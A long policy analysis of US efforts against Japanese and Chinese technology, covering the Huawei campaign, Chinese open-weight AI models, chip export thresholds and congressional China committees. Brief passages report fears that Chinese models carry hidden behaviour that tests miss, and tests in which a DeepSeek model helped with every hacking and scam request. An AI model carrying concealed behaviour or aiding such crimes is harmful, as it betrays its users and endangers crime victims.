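Japan was an ally that relied on American troops for its defence and belonged to the group of Western countries that kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Nobody in Washington seriously expected to fight it. The main complaint was about trade, and in 1986 American negotiators, who feared for their country's chip industry, wanted Japan to buy more American chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that American companies may sell to China. The purpose is almost the opposite, because a country that fears a rival's army may prefer to lose sales rather than strengthen it. Under the Match Act, Washington would also press Japan to sell fewer chip-making machines to China.

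The fear of 1983 was also narrower than the fear of losing a race to AGI. Kahn compared the situation to memory chips and thought the United States might lose its lead in an industry. Countries can win back an industry, as American chipmakers did within a decade. That recovery offers little comfort to someone who believes the first country to build AGI will keep its advantage forever.

Several things ended the alarm about Japan, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Japan's stock market crashed in 1990, and years of slow growth followed. South Korean companies undercut Japanese ones in memory chips, while personal computers made processors, an American strength, more valuable. The Fifth Generation project ended quietly. Japan had become less threatening, but American officials had not concluded that the threat was exaggerated. Cooper and Kahn, however, had privately thought the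 Fifth Generation threat exaggerated from early on.

The framing of Japan as a rival lasted little more than ten years, but that is weak grounds for expecting the same with China. Once Japan's economy faltered, the trade complaint lost its force, and there was no military dispute to sustain the alarm. Even after a long slump in China, Taiwan and the Chinese army would remain reasons for concern. The Japanese case also doesn't show that such alarm can fade while the rival is still gaining ground.

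The legal tools survived anyway. In 1992, after a French state-owned company tried to buy an American missile maker, Congress strengthened investment review through the defense authorization act. The act required a full investigation of certain purchases by buyers controlled by a foreign government, as the Joint Economic Committee's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2006) explains. *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (Jackson 2009) describes the intense scrutiny of the law in the mid-2000s, when a Chinese state oil company bid for the American firm Unocal. In 2018, largely because of China, Congress extended the reviews to some minority investments in technology companies, in the same defense authorization act that rewrote export-control law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 revived Pentagon funding for chip research on a larger scale, setting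 aside $2 billion for the Defense Department.

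## The campaign against Huawei as a template

Huawei, a private company founded in Shenzhen in 1987, makes equipment for telephone networks. Between 2012 and 2020 the United States responded to its rise with a congressional warning, a procurement ban, a trade listing, a rule that applied to foreign factories, pressure on allies, and payments to remove its equipment. Nobody designed these measures as a sequence, and six years separated the warning from the ban. But each left a law or an office that could be used against the next Chinese product.

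### The warning and the procurement ban

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published the results of a year-long investigation of Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. Its Republican chairman and senior Democrat concluded that neither company had adequately explained its ties to the Chinese state. They recommended that the government keep the companies' equipment out of its systems and that private carriers look for other suppliers. According to Converge Digest, ZTE replied that the committee had looked at where vendors were located, not at whether their equipment was secure, and had left out Western vendors whose equipment came from Chinese factories.

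The recommendations were not binding. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and it worked, as the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee now acknowledge.

Congress passed binding restrictions in August 2018, as section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Part A, in force from August 2019, bars the government from buying any system that uses the listed equipment as a "substantial or essential component", as quoted in *Section 889 Policies*. Part B, in force from August 2020, bars contracts with companies that use the equipment themselves, according to the Department of Defense. A company that sells boots to the Army could therefore lose its contract for using a Huawei router in its own office. The restrictions also reached recipients of federal grants in August 2020, according to the Election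 Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022). Section 889 thus changed what private firms bought without banning the equipment outright. Huawei sued, claiming that Congress had punished it without a trial, and lost in a federal court in Texas in February 2020.

### The listing and the rule that reached Taiwan

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which meant that controlled exports to them needed a licence. The department's stated reason was that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt sales outside China. A week after the listing, Donald Trump called Huawei very dangerous and said it might be part of a trade deal, which made it harder to tell whether the listing was a security measure or leverage in trade talks.

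The listing left a large gap because it did little to restrict goods made abroad. Under the ordinary rule, a foreign-made product bound for China needed an American licence only if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make a $100 phone processor that Huawei had designed in Shenzhen and ship it without a licence if it contained only $5 of such content. The American machines in TSMC's factory did not count as content because no part of them ended up in the chip.

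The foreign direct product rule applies based on how a product was made, not what is inside it. In May 2020 the Commerce Department widened the rule to require a licence when Huawei had designed a chip and the factory making it used certain American equipment, or foreign equipment based on American technology. TSMC's factory used such equipment, so the same $100 chip now needed a licence. Huawei could not avoid the rule by moving the order, because every advanced chip factory relied on such equipment.

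Huawei could still buy a processor designed by someone else, for example MediaTek, another Taiwanese company. In August the department stopped this by dropping the condition about design. From then on the rule applied if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip would go into a Huawei product.

TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei had briefly been the world's largest smartphone seller that summer. It sold its budget brand, Honor, in November, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. The rule still allowed sales under licence, and between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers. Officials used the same kind of rule in the chip controls of October 2022.

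### Allies and removal

The State Department ran the diplomatic side. In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded the Clean Network, a programme that asked governments and telephone companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of their networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of the year the department claimed more than 50 member countries. Joining created no legal duty, and some of those countries had decided against Huawei before the programme existed, so the number is a poor measure of what American pressure achieved.

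Britain is a better test. In January 2020, despite months of American lobbying, Boris Johnson's government let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In July it reversed that decision, banning British carriers from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after that December and ordering them to remove what they had by the end of 2027, although ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

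The government's stated reason was the American rule of May 2020. Without its usual chips, Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar ones, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it could no longer vouch for the products. The rule had changed the facts behind the January decision, which lobbying alone had failed to do. Johnson also faced a revolt in his own party, and Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong two weeks earlier, so he might have reversed the decision without the rule, though probably not so soon.

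The last step was to remove equipment already installed in the United States. A law of March 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission to repay small carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for this that December. Eligible costs came to about $5 billion, so the commission could cover only around 40 per cent of each claim. Congress added $3.08 billion in the defense authorization act of December 2024, twelve years after the original warning.

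### Was the campaign justified, and did it work?

Supporters of the campaign start from Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese company has no independent court where it can resist. Huawei answers that the law does not oblige it to put secret access into its products. Critics add that American law also makes American companies hand over data, but those companies fight such orders in court and sometimes win, which weakens the comparison. Still, a legal duty to help shows only what Beijing could demand, and it applies to every Chinese company, so singling out telephone equipment also requires an argument about how much damage the equipment could do.

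There is little public evidence that Huawei spied through its equipment. The 2012 committee put much of its evidence in a classified annex. In February 2020 Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, said that Huawei could secretly get into networks it had built, but the government published no technical evidence. Britain had engineers inspecting Huawei's source code for years. In 2019 the board that oversaw them reported serious defects, which the National Cyber Security Centre attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

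Supporters reply that proof of past spying is the wrong standard. A network's supplier has to keep updating it, so a clean inspection today does not rule out a hostile update during a crisis, when it would be too late to replace the equipment. This is a good reason to keep a supplier out of critical networks, but a much weaker reason to stop the same company from buying chips for phones.

The best evidence for acting early is the cost of replacing the equipment, billions of dollars that an enforceable rule in 2012 could have largely saved. Abroad, according to an article from Carnegie Mellon University, it was hard to tell countries to stop using Huawei once "good enough" equipment was in place, and American diplomacy began to sound like a sales call for American vendors. Warnings did little for developing countries that could not afford the alternatives.

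The Washington Examiner's *The TikTok playbook is now China's AI strategy* credits the export controls, the listings and the pressure on allies with stalling Huawei's global ambitions. These measures did set back its phone business outside China and its place in many Western networks, but Huawei remained the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment overall.

Huawei also recovered in chips. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak. Critics conclude that the rule pushed Huawei into building a Chinese supply chain that it would otherwise not have needed. Supporters can point out that the 2023 processor was made with older manufacturing technology than the one TSMC had made for Huawei three years earlier. Both are probably right, since the controls delayed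 Huawei and also gave it a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Which effect matters more depends on the value of a few years' delay. Delay was irrelevant to the campaign over telephone networks, which aimed to remove Huawei's equipment, but it matters a great deal to someone who believes that a country can win the race to AGI outright.

### The same procedure for Chinese AI

The joint House report of November 2026 extends the comparison to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run them. "The United States has seen this movie before," the two chairmen write, and they add the Chinese drone maker DJI to the examples of Huawei and ZTE. They seem to have had their conclusion in mind from the start. When the investigation opened in the spring, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, said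 that such models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

The committees found that American companies use Chinese models widely, though much of the use is hard to track. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) repeats their figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens (fragments of words). OpenRouter's customers choose between models as part of their work, so they may not be typical, but its records also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

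Companies use Chinese models mainly because of price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company pays the developer for access. Companies can also adapt an open model to their own data. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and Anysphere built a coding model for its Cursor platform on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The committees attribute much of China's progress to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The committees also believe China has a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent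 on it. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Their case on security is weaker. They warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy", because it could be true of any AI system, and notes that DoorDash, the third company in the investigation, already treats the models' output as untrusted. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, has less confidence in companies, and told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that they will always ignore security to save money up front.

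The 12 recommendations build on the Huawei procedure. Congress and the agencies would bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Companies would list the models inside their products in an "AI bill of materials". The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to the best American models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight it. The Huawei campaign included little comparable support for alternatives until 2022, when Congress set aside $1.5 billion for alternative wireless equipment.

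Nearly all of this concerns models that companies use today. The chairmen mention "Super Intelligence" as something America is racing to build, but their findings do not depend on anyone building AGI.

The executive branch had already acted before the warning. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, though it published the order only in October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to June.) According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the order also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, and contractors who find one must report it within three business days. Unlike Part B of section 889, the order lets contractors use DeepSeek in work unrelated to the government.

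### A model file and a radio on a mast

Much of the department's case against DeepSeek is that the company stores users' data on servers in China. That applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service, which do resemble Huawei equipment, since the Chinese company keeps running them. When an American company downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, its data need not go to China. The developer also cannot change or switch off that copy, so the best argument against Huawei, the risk of a hostile update, mostly does not apply. Withdrawing weights after their release has no practical effect, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

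In other respects, Chinese AI models pose a harder problem than Huawei's equipment did. British engineers could read Huawei's source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. The chairmen also argue that a model is harder to find than a radio, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3 when people looked at its configuration files. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months of work, though it doesn't involve removing physical equipment. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".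 Cursor also has another reason to do so, because its new owner, SpaceX, makes a competing model.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese AI companies to Huawei because of the business they build around their models. They give the weights away and sell the services that go with them, and customers come to depend on those services. On this view, the main concern is who supplies the cloud computing and the next version of the model, which a ban on the weight files would not address.

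Of the tools used against Huawei, trade restrictions are the least suited to published AI models. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, so anyone can still download the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the list. The foreign direct product rule worked because Huawei needed a steady supply of chips from factories that relied on American machines, whereas people can keep using a published model without anything more from its developer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is the supply of chips for training the next model.

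Allies may also be harder to persuade than in 2020, when they could turn to Ericsson or Nokia instead of Huawei. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. At an event that month, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said that much of the world would now be somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

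At home, a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration in July that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, as The Week's *AI* reports. The companies have an interest in the matter because they use the models, but they are probably right about the spread. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank that favours restrictions, cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The House chairmen describe attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a DeepSeek model. A procurement ban would keep such models out of American offices but would not stop criminals from downloading them anywhere in the world.

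## Chip controls: how a tool aimed at China became AGI policy

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but training a better one takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few suppliers can provide. In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to these chips, citing military computing to justify the first rules. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had expanded the rules into a worldwide licensing system that also covered the most advanced AI models.

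### Why chips

Researchers can estimate in advance how much arithmetic it will take to train a language model. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training in 2022, can do 312 trillion operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand A100s would need about a month to train GPT-3. Data and good methods matter too, but they are harder to control than chips, which customs officers can seize, because they are hard to count and easy to copy.

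The supply also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

*A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), a Cairo Review essay hostile to the chip controls, traces them to two sources. One was "compute governance", the proposal to steer AI by restricting the hardware it needs. It came from people worried about advanced AI in general, and an early statement appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose contributors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. The other was Washington's growing interest in "choke point" technologies. According to the essay, concern about anyone misusing AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China.

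People who wanted to govern AI through chips focused on foreign developers partly because the law already provided a way to restrict them. Limiting computing power for everybody would have required the government to regulate American laboratories, which no agency had clear authority to do. Congress had provided authority over exports in 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, could put a rule into force at once and take comments afterwards. When companies complained about the speed of the 2022 rule, the bureau replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

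### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting all its connections in both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

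Multiplying operations per second by their bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The condition on data exchange mattered because developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly pass results to each other. The bureau would, by default, refuse most applications.

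The A100 met both conditions. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give a score of 4,992, and its links to other graphics chips carry 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced a version for China, the A800, with those links cut to 400. Its connection to the host computer adds 64, for a total of 464, so the A800 needed no licence under these thresholds. The following year Nvidia introduced the H800, a version of the faster H100 that also had slower links.

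The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023. It said it had learned that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those inside. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on data exchange, renamed the old score "total processing performance", and added "performance density", which is roughly that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with a score of at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

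The A800 still scored 4,992, so its slower links no longer exempted it. It also failed the density test, because its area of 826 square millimetres gave it a density of about 6.04. The density test was meant to stop Nvidia from selling three small chips, each scoring about 1,660, in place of one A100 and leaving the buyer to join them together.

| Nvidia chip | Links to other graphics chips (gigabytes a second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Over the 2022 thresholds? | Over the 2023 thresholds? |
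|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 around the new thresholds. A lower band of the 2023 rule, which required exporters to notify the bureau and wait 25 days, began at a score of 2,400 for chips of the H20's density, and the H20 scored 32 points below that. The bureau had written its thresholds around training, but the H20's fast memory and full-speed links still made it good at inference, which means running a finished model for users.

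The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because the bureau had evidence that Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres outside China. The bureau would usually approve sales to these countries unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It did not forbid renting chips remotely, and only asked cloud companies how they might check who their customers were.

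### Memory, country limits and model weights

In December 2024 the bureau targeted what Chinese firms needed to build their own AI chips. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which The Cairo Review describes as spread across the whole Chinese chip supply chain, and extended its controls to more manufacturing tools. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. The rule covered stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production.

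The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the department announced controls on both chips and certain closed AI models. Advanced chips now needed a licence for export anywhere in the world, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, but the consequences depended on the country:

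- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had an exception that let most sales go ahead. It excluded local branches of companies from elsewhere, according to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, so a Chinese firm could not simply buy through an office in Tokyo.
- **Most other countries**, among them India, Israel and Poland, each had a limit of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this was enough for some 50,000 of them. Data-centre operators that the government had vetted could import more.
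- **China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo** still faced a presumption of refusal.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 300 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. Open-weight models were exempt. A little over a year earlier, Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set the same threshold for safety reporting, requiring American developers to tell the government about training runs above that size.

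The October 2022 controls appear not to have covered model weights, although Transformer lists weights among the restricted items. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) describes the four entries that the rule added to the control list, which cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, chip-making equipment, and software for developing or producing such computers. The official abstract of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls the framework's control on weights "new". A control on weights comes closer than any chip rule to a control on AGI itself, so one in 2022 would have been good evidence that officials were already thinking about AGI.

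The control on weights had almost no time to work. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), and the Trump administration abandoned the whole rule that week.

### What the officials had in mind

The 2022 rule appeared about eight weeks before ChatGPT. In its published reasons, the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, jam signals, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and watch its own citizens. The bureau named artificial intelligence repeatedly and cited Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it did not give AGI as a reason.

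Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had set out the broader policy in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in fields such as advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing. People could agree with all of this whether they expected AGI soon or had never heard of it.

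The thresholds are better evidence of what officials wanted to restrict. Simulations of nuclear explosions rely mainly on 64-bit arithmetic. The A100 performs fewer than 20 trillion of these operations a second, which gives it a score under 1,300. It passed the threshold of 4,800 only because of the shorter, less precise arithmetic that AI uses, so whoever chose the formula was clearly aiming at AI. But the same rule restricted equipment for making flash memory, which phones use to store photographs, and an official who cared only about AGI would have had little reason to include that.

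The claim that some officials did have AGI in mind comes from later reporting. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to Jason Matheny and a few others who had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. Matheny's background makes an interest in AGI plausible, but it does not show what he argued in meetings. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that the administration was "reportedly" motivated in part by the goal of an AGI lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, so the two accounts are not independent.

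The Axios report of January 2025 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that the officials had calculated each move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". The phrase refers to AI, not AGI. The officials were also speaking anonymously at the end of their time in office, more than two years after the first rule. ChatGPT had since changed what people thought AI policy was about, and the officials may have sincerely remembered their earlier decisions as more farsighted than they were.

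The absence of AGI from the 2022 text doesn't settle whether it was a motive either. Officials needed reasons that fitted the export-control statute and that allies would take seriously, and a warning about AGI would have sounded eccentric to many people that autumn. It is documented that AI was a target, but the evidence that AGI was a motive comes from recollections and the biographies of a few officials. It was probably a motive for some of them, but the rule did not depend on it, because colleagues who worried only about missiles could support the same thresholds.

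The later rules are harder to explain without AGI. In 2023 the bureau justified the controls by citing the danger of "frontier" models and large "dual-use" foundation models, although the harms it listed were still mostly weapons, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks. The Diffusion Rule fits a purely military purpose less well. The Cairo Review objects that no Chinese firm with military work would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, so stopping Chinese companies from using data centres abroad would do little to hold back China's military. This is only partly right, since a company could train a general model abroad on public text, bring the weights home and adapt them there. But that concern is about highly capable general models, so it is much closer to a concern about AGI than to the one about weapons design cited in 2022.

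### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls point to a large and lasting gap in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in the group's data and China about 15 per cent, though the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in giving a low figure. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had no interest in making the controls look effective, and he said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

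Some of the gap would exist without any controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) puts expected Chinese spending on AI in 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion by four American companies. It also reports that many new Chinese data centres were underused and that Xi Jinping had tried to cool investment. The underuse counts against the view that chips are the main constraint, although data centres full of older chips can sit idle while developers wait for better ones.

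Critics most often cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 helped to cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion. Phenomenal World argues that R1 is a problem for the ban's supporters because either the ban worked and DeepSeek succeeded without American chips, or DeepSeek got hold of banned chips and the ban failed. The House Select Committee took the second view, concluding that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

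DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 export thresholds, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the autumn of 2023. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, V3 is mainly evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly drawn, and weaker evidence about how a Chinese laboratory would fare under the thresholds that replaced them.

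V3 is a harder case for regulation based on counting operations. It took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the same rule of thumb as for GPT-3, counting only the parameters active for each token. That is about a thirtieth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights, yet V3 led to a model that alarmed Washington. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful each year. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, which supports the controls, drew a different lesson in May 2025, when he said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute", according to The Cairo Review.

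Smuggling weakens the controls, though nobody knows by how much. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be a large number compared with Huawei's output. Phenomenal World cites a black market of $1 billion, which is small compared with what Chinese companies spend openly. Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. This was largely legal, and the new bills in Congress are meant to stop it.

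Like the campaign against Huawei, the controls also encouraged substitution by giving Chinese chip suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. That effect is hard to separate from Beijing's own desire for substitution. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials promptly told companies not to buy the chip, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. Since Beijing turned down foreign chips it could have had, it would probably have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls, though less urgently.

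The Cairo Review puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing how it reached the figure. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced much broader controls on them, which threatened American manufacturers well outside the AI industry. The essay's gravest warning is that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it came to believe that American companies were close to AGI and were getting there on chips made in Taiwan. This is speculation, but it follows from the supporters' premise that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage.

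The controls may also have changed what Chinese laboratories are trying to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer in 2026 that betting everything on ever more computing power would make no sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. They have concentrated on efficiency and on applying AI across industry. Critics of the rivalry framing cite this as evidence that China was never racing to AGI. But this focus may be partly an effect of the controls, and if so, a Chinese laboratory with all the chips it wanted might behave more like an American one.

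## The China committees in Congress and the TikTok law

The Commerce Department wrote the chip controls using powers that Congress had granted it. Congress also has its own bodies that study only China. Two of them, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the House Select Committee, follow China's rise as an economic and military rival. Neither can pass a law, but both can examine China's role in almost any technology.

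### Mandates

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, the same month the United States made normal trade relations with China permanent. Some members of Congress feared that the trade would strengthen a military rival. The Commission reports on what that trade means for national security and can recommend laws or administrative action, but its recommendations are not binding. The leaders of both parties in each chamber appoint its 12 members, who come from outside Congress. They hold public hearings and publish a long report every autumn.

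The Commission's 2026 report, published on 18 November, has a part on "China's Technology Ambitions", with one chapter on data and another on the AI stack. Under its mandate, the Commission can easily examine how a Chinese laboratory gets its chips, but it would struggle to justify a chapter on an accident at an American laboratory. It can still advise on what the United States should build, as it did in 2024 when it recommended a national programme to reach AGI.

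The House created the Select Committee on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with 146 Democrats in favour, VOA reports. An earlier attempt had failed because Republicans could not agree terms with then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, according to Wikipedia's *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. Republicans ran their own China Task Force instead, and many of its proposals won support from both parties. The new committee's mandate is to investigate the economic, technological and security progress of China's ruling party and the party's competition with America, and to recommend policy. The founding resolution gave the committee no authority to act on bills, but it can issue subpoenas, and in April 2025 it sent them to three Chinese state telephone companies.

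The House Select Committee on China therefore has to advance its proposals through other committees. In Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024), Rob Wittman, who chaired an Armed Services subcommittee, singled out its recommendations on deterring an invasion of Taiwan. Members can also promote proposals on other committees where they sit. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, is also on the Appropriations Committee, and the Select Committee's *House Passes Select Committee National Security Wins in Funding Legislation* (2026) lists policies he supported there that went into a spending bill in January 2026.

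Congress's attention to China has kept growing. *The Big Picture*, a review by the consultancy The Asia Group, counts 56 congressional hearings on China in 2025, 47 per cent more than in 2024. Among House committees, the Select Committee, Foreign Affairs and Homeland Security held the most.

No standing committee, the permanent kind that can send bills to the floor, had AGI as its subject. In the House, Energy and Commerce deals with most technology companies, and the Science Committee oversees federal research. Wikipedia's *List of United States House of Representatives committees* includes a Financial Services subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name, after digital assets and financial technology. Zoe Lofgren, who expects to chair the Science Committee in 2027, named quantum technology, fusion and AI as her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make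 Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Members who worried about AGI had to persuade a busy committee to make room for it, while those who worried about Chinese AGI could go to a committee whose staff were already looking for the next Chinese technology.

That difference made it easier for the China-competition coalition to absorb advanced AI, but the outcome wasn't inevitable. The House had just set up a committee on China, a subject that crossed existing committee jurisdictions, and it could have done the same for advanced AI.

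### The annual defense bill

A recommendation also needs a bill that will pass. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 15,000 bills and resolutions, and fewer than 300 became law. By contrast, Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961. The act covers military pay and weapons programmes, and few members want to justify a vote against it.

The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version of the bill, and other members try to add amendments in committee or on the floor. The leaders of the two committees then negotiate a single text, often without a formal conference. If a provision falls within another committee's area, they normally ask that committee's chairman and senior minority member to agree to it. Both chambers then vote on the whole package, which can run to thousands of pages.

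A measure can become law without its own Senate vote if a handful of people consent, but any one of them can block it by refusing. The sponsors of the chip bills faced both possibilities in December 2026, when they needed Tim Scott's agreement. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed from the same act.

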